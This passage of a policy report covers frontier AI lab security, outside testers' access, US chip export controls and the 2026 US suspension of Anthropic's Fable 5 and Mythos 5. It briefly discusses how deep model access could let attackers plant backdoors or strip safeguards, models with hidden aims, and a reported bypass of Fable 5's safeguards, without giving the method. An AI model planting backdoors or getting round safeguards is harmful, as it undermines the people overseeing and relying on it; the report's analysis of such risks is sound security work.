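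The most workable arrangement is probably to set a modest legal minimum for security at all frontier developers, inspect them regularly, and have the government help them against the strongest attackers. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government open its penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and staff-vetting programmes to AI developers. This would reduce companies' costs and use skills the state already has. Secrecy would still be a concern, because if an intelligence agency both protects the companies and decides what they may publish, an outside body such as a congressional committee or a court needs to be able to review its decisions.

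### When safety testers become a way in

Safety rules often encourage developers to let outsiders examine their models, which conflicts with security rules that call for giving as few people access as possible. Hurel and colleagues studied this conflict through three workshops and further consultations, involving 39 experts in all. They found that every kind of access carries some risk. The project did not cover open-weight models or testing by government regulators. Google supported the work.

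The risk depends on what the tester can access. Someone who can only send questions to a model might collect enough answers to distill part of it. Someone who can read the weights might copy them, and access to the training data might reveal how to build a similar model. The researchers consider permission to change the model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Even a harmless-looking test report can help an attacker, since it may describe weaknesses the developer has not fixed.

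A foreign agency could gain access through an honest tester by stealing the tester's password, or by using an account that the developer forgot to close when the work ended. Small testing organisations probably have weaker defences than the developers they examine, so a spy might find it easier to attack the tester.

Outside access has led to a leak at least once. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples come from outside the testing of frontier models and that some of the threats are hypothetical. The LLaMA leak is also a poor guide to the risks of careful testing, because Meta gave researchers copies of the weights, and testers now rarely need their own copy.

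Shutting testers out would also create risks. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, warns that claims about loss of control may soon become hard to verify without deeper access. A model that behaves well in conversation may have hidden aims, or a backdoor planted by a foreign state, that a tester could detect only by examining its internals. Deep outside testing can therefore improve security as well as safety.

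Several measures would give testers more access while limiting what they can take away. A developer can put the weights in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware where testers can run experiments without exporting the model. It can also give testers passwords that expire automatically, limit each account to one task, and record what testers do. Hurel and colleagues also recommend checking a tester's own security before granting access, and using contracts that require testers to destroy data and forbid them to collect answers for distillation. Illinois's on-site reading rule for auditors is a simple way to limit what they can take away.

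These precautions can weaken the test. A developer that records every query learns what the testers are looking for and could prepare its next model to pass. To reduce this risk, an independent custodian could hold the logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak. Strict vetting may also exclude foreign experts or small organisations that can't pay for secure offices. It therefore makes sense to reserve the strictest precautions for testers who can read or change the weights, and keep ordinary question-and-answer testing fairly open.

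Government testers could do some of the most sensitive work. CEPA, an American think tank, notes that national AI institutes have access to national security information that private testers lack. The institutes can also employ people with security clearances, but they are less independent of the state. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats access by governments separately from access by independent testers because the two serve different purposes. A government could reasonably want to see a model first for intelligence reasons, while the public needs a tester who is free to report problems.

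Government computers are not always safe either. In November 2026, Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A developer would therefore have good reason to ask even government testers to work on the developer's protected machines instead of taking a copy of the weights.

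## How do export controls on chips and models respond to these differences?

The United States decides who may buy its AI chips mainly by judging how likely China is to end up using them. Other countries' AI safety rules have had almost no influence on these decisions. Since the start of 2025, Washington has abandoned a worldwide system of chip quotas, made separate deals with the Gulf states, allowed some sales to China and restricted the renting of chips abroad.

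### What a state can withhold

A government that doesn't trust how another state would use or guard advanced AI can restrict exports of what that state needs to build or run it. Chips are the easiest to restrict because they are physical objects, a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them, and very few companies make the best ones. Chipmaking machines have even fewer suppliers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Controls on model weights and rented computing are harder to enforce because no physical goods pass through customs.

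| What a state withholds | What this makes harder | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Training and running large models | Stockpiles, smuggling, renting abroad, domestic chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | Making many advanced chips at home | Older machines, at higher cost and with more faulty chips |
| Remote computing | Renting large clusters in other countries | Front companies, small rentals |
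| Closed weights | Legally acquiring a copy | Theft, distillation |
| Published weights | Getting future releases | Copies already downloaded |

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to train a frontier model called Maple. It can't legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, and controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many good chips Chinese factories can make. But until November 2026 it could rent the forbidden chips from a data centre in another country, a gap that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) describes. It could also reduce the number of chips it needed by starting from an open-weight model and distilling a closed one. Each control would make Maple slower or more expensive to build, but none would prevent the developer from building it.

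### The quotas that never took effect

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy chips almost freely, while China and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries would each have had a quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, though small orders would not have counted towards it.

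The rule let a company bring more chips into any middle-group country if the company became a "validated end user", which required its data centres to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. A global cloud company with this status could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries.

It also created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, calls this control largely symbolic because of its exemptions, including one for any model whose weights are public. This is too harsh on that exemption, since guarding weights that are already public achieves nothing.

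Other critics thought the rule would drive customers away. From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* argued that it left space for China to become the default partner of poorer countries, although it praised the exemption for open models. Tech Policy Press's *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warned that broad restrictions could push activity into other jurisdictions and leave officials knowing less about where models go.

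In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from industry and American allies. The formal repeal came only in November 2026 and also removed the category for model weights. The Commerce Department can still send orders to individual developers, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

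### Selling to China after all

American controls on chips for China depend partly on the product and partly on the buyer (Steinfeld 2025). A limit on the product gives sellers a reason to design chips that fall just below it. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia made slower chips for the Chinese market. The US government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them.

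In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20 as well. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule under which officials review applications to export chips of the H200's class to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. For each product, the total computing power Nvidia ships to Chinese customers may be at most half of what it sells to American customers.

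Taking a share of the revenue doesn't improve security, because the payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to a rival's army. The better argument for the sales is that the H200 is a generation old, and that Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. Whether that outweighs the extra computing power China gains depends on how many chips it would have had without the sales.

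### Chips for promises in the Gulf

The Gulf agreements are the clearest case of a government trading hardware for security promises. Trump visited the region in May 2025, the same week his administration dropped the diffusion rule. The United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually meant to draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

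In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of chips, and to invest in data centres in the United States. G42 had already cut ties with Chinese suppliers to win American trust.

The first approvals for Gulf-owned companies were much smaller than the plan. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even so, 35,000 of these chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

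The department described the conditions only as rigorous security and reporting requirements, and American law generally keeps the contents of export licences confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often anyone inspects the data centres or what the inspectors look for. Counting the chips should be fairly easy, because a full rack of them weighs more than a tonne and is hard to smuggle out. Checking who uses them is harder, because a Chinese company could rent them over the internet. An inspector would need customer records as well as a list of serial numbers.

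The plan to give most of the chips to American operators helps here, since those companies have staff and assets that American courts can reach. The US government can also refuse the next shipment. This threat should stay useful because AI chips become outdated within a few years, but it is weaker if the buyer can get good chips from China.

### Closing the rental gap

The rules changed again on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extends the controls to cover renting chips as well as owning them. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.) Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a significant amount of computing to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in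 China or another arms-embargoed country. Officials will consider applications case by case.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s reach that threshold. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so Maple's developer would need far more computing power than the threshold amount.

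The developer might try to rent 700 chips at each of a hundred data centres. The rule counts linked data centres as one, and unlinked ones are badly suited to training a single large model because the chips need to exchange results constantly. But small, separate rentals would still let the developer run experiments, generate training data or serve customers.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed. This spares Chinese shopping and video companies, but the exemption will be hard to police because chips that rank videos can often train language models too. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue.

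The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary considered these countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The agency says it may impose import restrictions or tougher export rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

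A third part covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they had good evidence otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country to which exports need a licence.

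Enforcement is the obvious weakness, because sellers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and front companies are set up to hide who owns them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about the government's capacity to enforce the rule and its reasons for choosing these five countries.

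### Why published weights escape

American export law has long exempted published information, and weights that anyone may download count as published. Licensing them would also be impractical, because a licence names a sender, a recipient and a purpose, and a developer that posts a file online doesn't know who will download it. Just Security makes a similar point about models' answers. The law was designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model keeps producing new text for users who may be anonymous.

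American licence requirements also can't stop foreign developers from publishing their own models, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese government could block open releases under its draft export controls, but it plans to license them automatically.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, the steps people must go through to get or use a technology. Open models have few of these. A government can act before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. After publication, it can restrict the chips needed to run the model for millions of users or to train a better version. Chip restrictions would slow a large company or an army, but they would barely hinder a criminal running one copy on a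 few rented chips.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States can't control the whole supply chain alone because much of it lies in other countries. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. This list comes from Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which carries an agency report of the State Department's announcement. InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, counts only nine governments because it omits Singapore.

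The signatories agreed on a common way to identify technologies that would give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage if it stole or bought them. They will do the same for infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems. They called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both and proposed five working groups, including one on security.

The declaration doesn't name China, but *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), from Japan's Jiji Press, describes it as a message to Beijing days before a summit between the two countries. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

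So far the declaration is mostly a statement of intent. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that it leaves implementation open. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the wider initiative, Pax Silica, but public records don't show how much of that money Congress has approved or how much has been spent. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he is still optimistic about its prospects.

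The ten did not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC, and these absences matter more for chips. InternetUA reports that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

Signing did not give a country easier access to chips. The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*), but its companies still need licences. The Commerce Department published the rule that lists Singapore as a diversion risk within a day or so of Singapore's signing as a trusted partner.

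### Have the controls worked?

Export controls have not kept all restricted chips out of China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how uncertain the scale of smuggling is. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion. These are allegations so far.

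Chinese companies could rent access to restricted chips abroad without smuggling them. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes concern that China could use Nvidia's chips this way through data centres in Southeast Asia. The US government left that route open for four years after it restricted the chips themselves, so the record up to 2026 shows only how the controls worked with a large gap in them.

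Stockpiles also delayed the controls' effect. The Republic of Agora (2025) repeats a report that DeepSeek trained a strong 2024 model on chips it had stockpiled before October 2022. DeepSeek said it trained its next model, V3, on H800s, slower chips that Nvidia designed for China and could legally sell there until late 2023. The first three years of controls are therefore weak evidence of how Chinese companies would manage without American chips.

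Chinese factories have replaced only part of the chip supply lost to export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and Huawei has had more than a year to expand since then. Still, chip supply does seem to constrain Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement carries some weight because Chinese developers might be expected to play down such a weakness.

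The best Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to the American ones. InternetUA cites analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence who think the two countries are moving towards parity in AI but expect the United States to keep its lead in the most powerful base models. Supporters and opponents of controls both cite the small gap, but it is weak evidence for either side because nobody knows how large it would be without controls, and distillation probably narrows it.

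Comparing single models also leaves out much of what chips are used for. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips may still train one excellent model by choosing its experiments carefully, but it can't run as many experiments, serve as many customers or operate as many agents at once. If AI's military and economic value comes from running millions of copies of a model, export controls could matter a great deal even when benchmark scores are almost equal.

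Just Security fairly summarises the sceptical view that controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open models and developer networks spread innovation too widely. It still sees value in controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. That distinction is sensible because a smuggler can hide a few hundred chips, but a lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs constant service from its manufacturer.

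### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

Steinfeld argues that controls can defeat their own purpose by giving the Chinese government and Chinese firms more reason to develop technology at home, including in directions the United States can't control. Before 2022, a company like Alibaba could buy the best chips from Nvidia and had little reason to risk its products on a weaker Chinese alternative. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no other supplier, and those customers' money and complaints help it improve.

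The usual reply is that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. It set up a large state semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan the next year, long before the AI controls. This reply gained support in 2025, when Washington allowed H20 sales again and Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. If American restrictions were the main cause of the push for self-reliance, relaxing them should have weakened it. But after three years of restrictions, Beijing may have already decided not to depend on American supplies, and one episode can't rule that out.

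Both sides may be right about different periods. Controls can slow China for several years while its factories catch up, but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when AI becomes decisive. A stronger Huawei in the 2030s is acceptable to someone who expects the next five years to matter most, but not to someone who expects a long, even contest. The equipment controls help in either case because they slow China's shift to domestic chips, which the chip controls encourage.

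The need for allies' cooperation complicates export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) questions whether controls on China can be as effective as their advocates claim, drawing on CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. China is a far bigger customer than the Soviet Union was, so each ally gives up more by refusing to sell.

Other countries can also seek independence from Washington. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the June 2026 order against Anthropic and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Frontier models take far longer than a few days to train, so the order affected only how these models were advertised. But customers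 who have seen an American service disappear without warning may find the advertising persuasive.

### Have safety rules ever counted?

American export controls have depended on alliances, ownership and the risk of diversion, and hardly ever on how a country regulates AI. Under the diffusion rule, for example, only ten of the EU's 27 member states were in the top group, although the EU's AI Act applies in all of them. Poland and Portugal, which are also NATO allies, faced quotas even though their developers would be subject to the same safety duties as Germany's. Japan was in the top group despite its much lighter AI law.

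The November 2026 rule works in the same way. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive advanced chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one needs a licence, even though both are subject to the same Malaysian law. The UAE has no general AI law and has won approval for tens of thousands of chips.

Some conditions come closer to addressing domestic rules, but they mostly concern security. The diffusion rule would have doubled a middle-group country's quota if its government signed an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and technology security. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 comes closest to an exception, because the two companies gave both governments assurances about "responsible" AI as well as security, but these assurances were not a judgement on Emirati law.

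The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rental rule partly on safety grounds, because advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction, which is also the first concern of California's law. California's law regulates how developers behave, while the export rule keeps computing power from particular owners. A Chinese company could comply fully with California's law and still be refused the chips, because American officials fear what the Chinese state would do with a model that worked as intended.

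It would also be awkward for Washington to demand safety rules from its customers when it has no federal law on frontier models itself. If anything, the San Francisco Declaration leans against such demands, since the working group that deals most directly with domestic regulation is supposed to promote "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

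## Who may use the strongest models, and who decides?

Until 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves who could use their models. That June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using two of its models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a third model. Officials published no criteria for either decision, and close allies lost access too.

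### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

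The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter.

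The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic shut both down for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was and how Anthropic responded to it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do what Fable 5 had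 done in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order could not withdraw.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The department has not published an evaluation that contradicts this.

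The weakness also doesn't explain the order's scope well. A ban on foreigners would not stop an American criminal, and the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, where the flaw was reported. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears about China, though Semafor could not establish which organisation had used Mythos or how. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave a similar reason, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

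On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, though Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were due to get the model back.

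Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return for the withdrawal to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

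### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic applied to nearly everyone on Earth.

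Outside lawyers had to guess at the legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cites two authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about this risk. But it finds no precedent for turning a rule about countries such as China and Russia into a licence requirement for every foreign person.

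The ban was slightly narrower than the term "foreign national" suggests, because American export law does not count lawful permanent residents as "foreign persons". A French engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify her.

The main legal dispute is whether a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control. Of these, the model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw.

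The government could also try to control dangerous outputs. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberweapon. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter names the models, not particular outputs.

Export controls fit access least well. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on that advice since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

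Government lawyers could answer that a model differs from ordinary cloud software because a customer can distill it and so take part of the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because export rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The comparison is good but incomplete, because it concerns only foreigners in the United States, and the rules treat sending a program abroad differently.

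The digital rights group EFF argues that restricting AI models raises the same free-speech concern as the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. In that fight, it helped persuade courts that the Constitution protects code as speech. But the encryption cases were about people who wanted to publish their own code, whereas Anthropic's customers were using a service whose code and weights stayed secret.

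Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it "novel and uncertain". They may differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote the day before the letter became public. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the reading most favourable to the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On that reading, a sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical facts later.

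The legal software company Legion sued on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed Legion's immediate complaint and made a court ruling on the department's powers less likely.

Members of Congress objected to the process as well as the law. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had tested all developers' models against the same standard and who would decide when to restore access. In July Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so a bank's request to export one restricted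 machine may get more government scrutiny than the decision to switch off Fable 5 did.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

Many people in the industry suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order.

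OpenAI's next release weakened this explanation. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected users. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved.

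The government approved customers case by case, using criteria that TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes as unclear. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the delay to the open launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

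Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its restraint voluntary. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that companies cannot safely refuse such requests. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but believes the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public can have it.

Officials' remarks support him. When Lutnick restored Fable 5, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kessler came close to admitting that refusal has consequences when he told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers do not follow the voluntary route.

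People on the political right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary testing programme in Trump's executive order an involuntary approval system in practice. The free-market R Street Institute described the Fable order as the mandatory clearance that the executive order had said it would not create. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee took GPT-5.6 as evidence that Anthropic was not a special case.

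The two cases show how the government can make a developer wait. They do not prove that every developer now needs permission, because both occurred in one month, while officials were still writing the framework. An ordinary licensing system differs mainly in the protection it gives applicants. A drug company knows which trials it must run, receives reasons if the regulator refuses, and can go to court, whereas an AI developer has no published standard to meet. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

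Secrecy makes favouritism easy to commit and hard to prove. Conner imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic one, or delays a company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. He has no evidence that either has happened. His organisation opposes the administration, but any government could abuse an unpublished list.

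The opposing argument is that officials can't spend a year consulting the public about a rule if a newly released model can break into power stations. The order's critics mostly accept this. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei had published a similar proposal days before Lutnick's letter arrived.

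Acting fast also has drawbacks. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the ban took the best tools away from network defenders, according to DW. Attackers could continue using other models. The case for acting fast is therefore strongest when a model can do something that no other available model can. Anthropic's tests suggest that other available models could also produce the behaviour in Amazon's report.

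An order that expired after 30 days, unless officials gave their reasons to a court, would meet most of both sides' concerns. Thirty days would have been long enough for the Fable dispute, which took 18 days to resolve. The government would also have had to produce more than verbal evidence to extend the order.

### What allies received

Europe had been trying to get access to Mythos for weeks before the ban. CPO Magazine reported that selected American and British organisations could use the earlier Mythos Preview when the EU could not. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to one of its new models. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

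Anthropic then relented. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The next day Anthropic offered access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Ten days later Lutnick's order cut off access for the foreign organisations.

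Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, DW reported from the G7 summit in France. At the same summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Commission negotiated with the White House instead of Anthropic. The Commission's spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder.

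The partial return of 26 June shows that being a US ally counted for little. The approved organisations were all American, but their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too. A British engineer at an approved American water company could therefore use the model to look for flaws in the company's control systems, but an engineer at a British water company could not. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who thought it odd that the same administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China.

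Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, of the Dutch far right, among those who called for Europe to build its own AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the ban as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees that it was a kill switch deliberately aimed at Europe. His account of the motive is more convincing, since the order affected every country and Anthropic's American customers lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon that lost its software overnight would be harmed whatever the motive.

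The order also conflicted with Washington's own trade policy, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes. Since July 2025 the administration has run a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. A government that buys such a package has to assume that the model in it will keep working, and after June it had reason to doubt that.

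Foreign partners did not immediately regain all the access they had lost. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the American government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international members. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presumed but could not confirm that the EU would regain access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models and that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again.

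The August framework leaves unclear whether developers can share their models with foreign governments, a question Conner listed as open in October. If they can't, Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, might have to wait until American officials have finished. Allies would then learn about dangerous abilities later than they do now.

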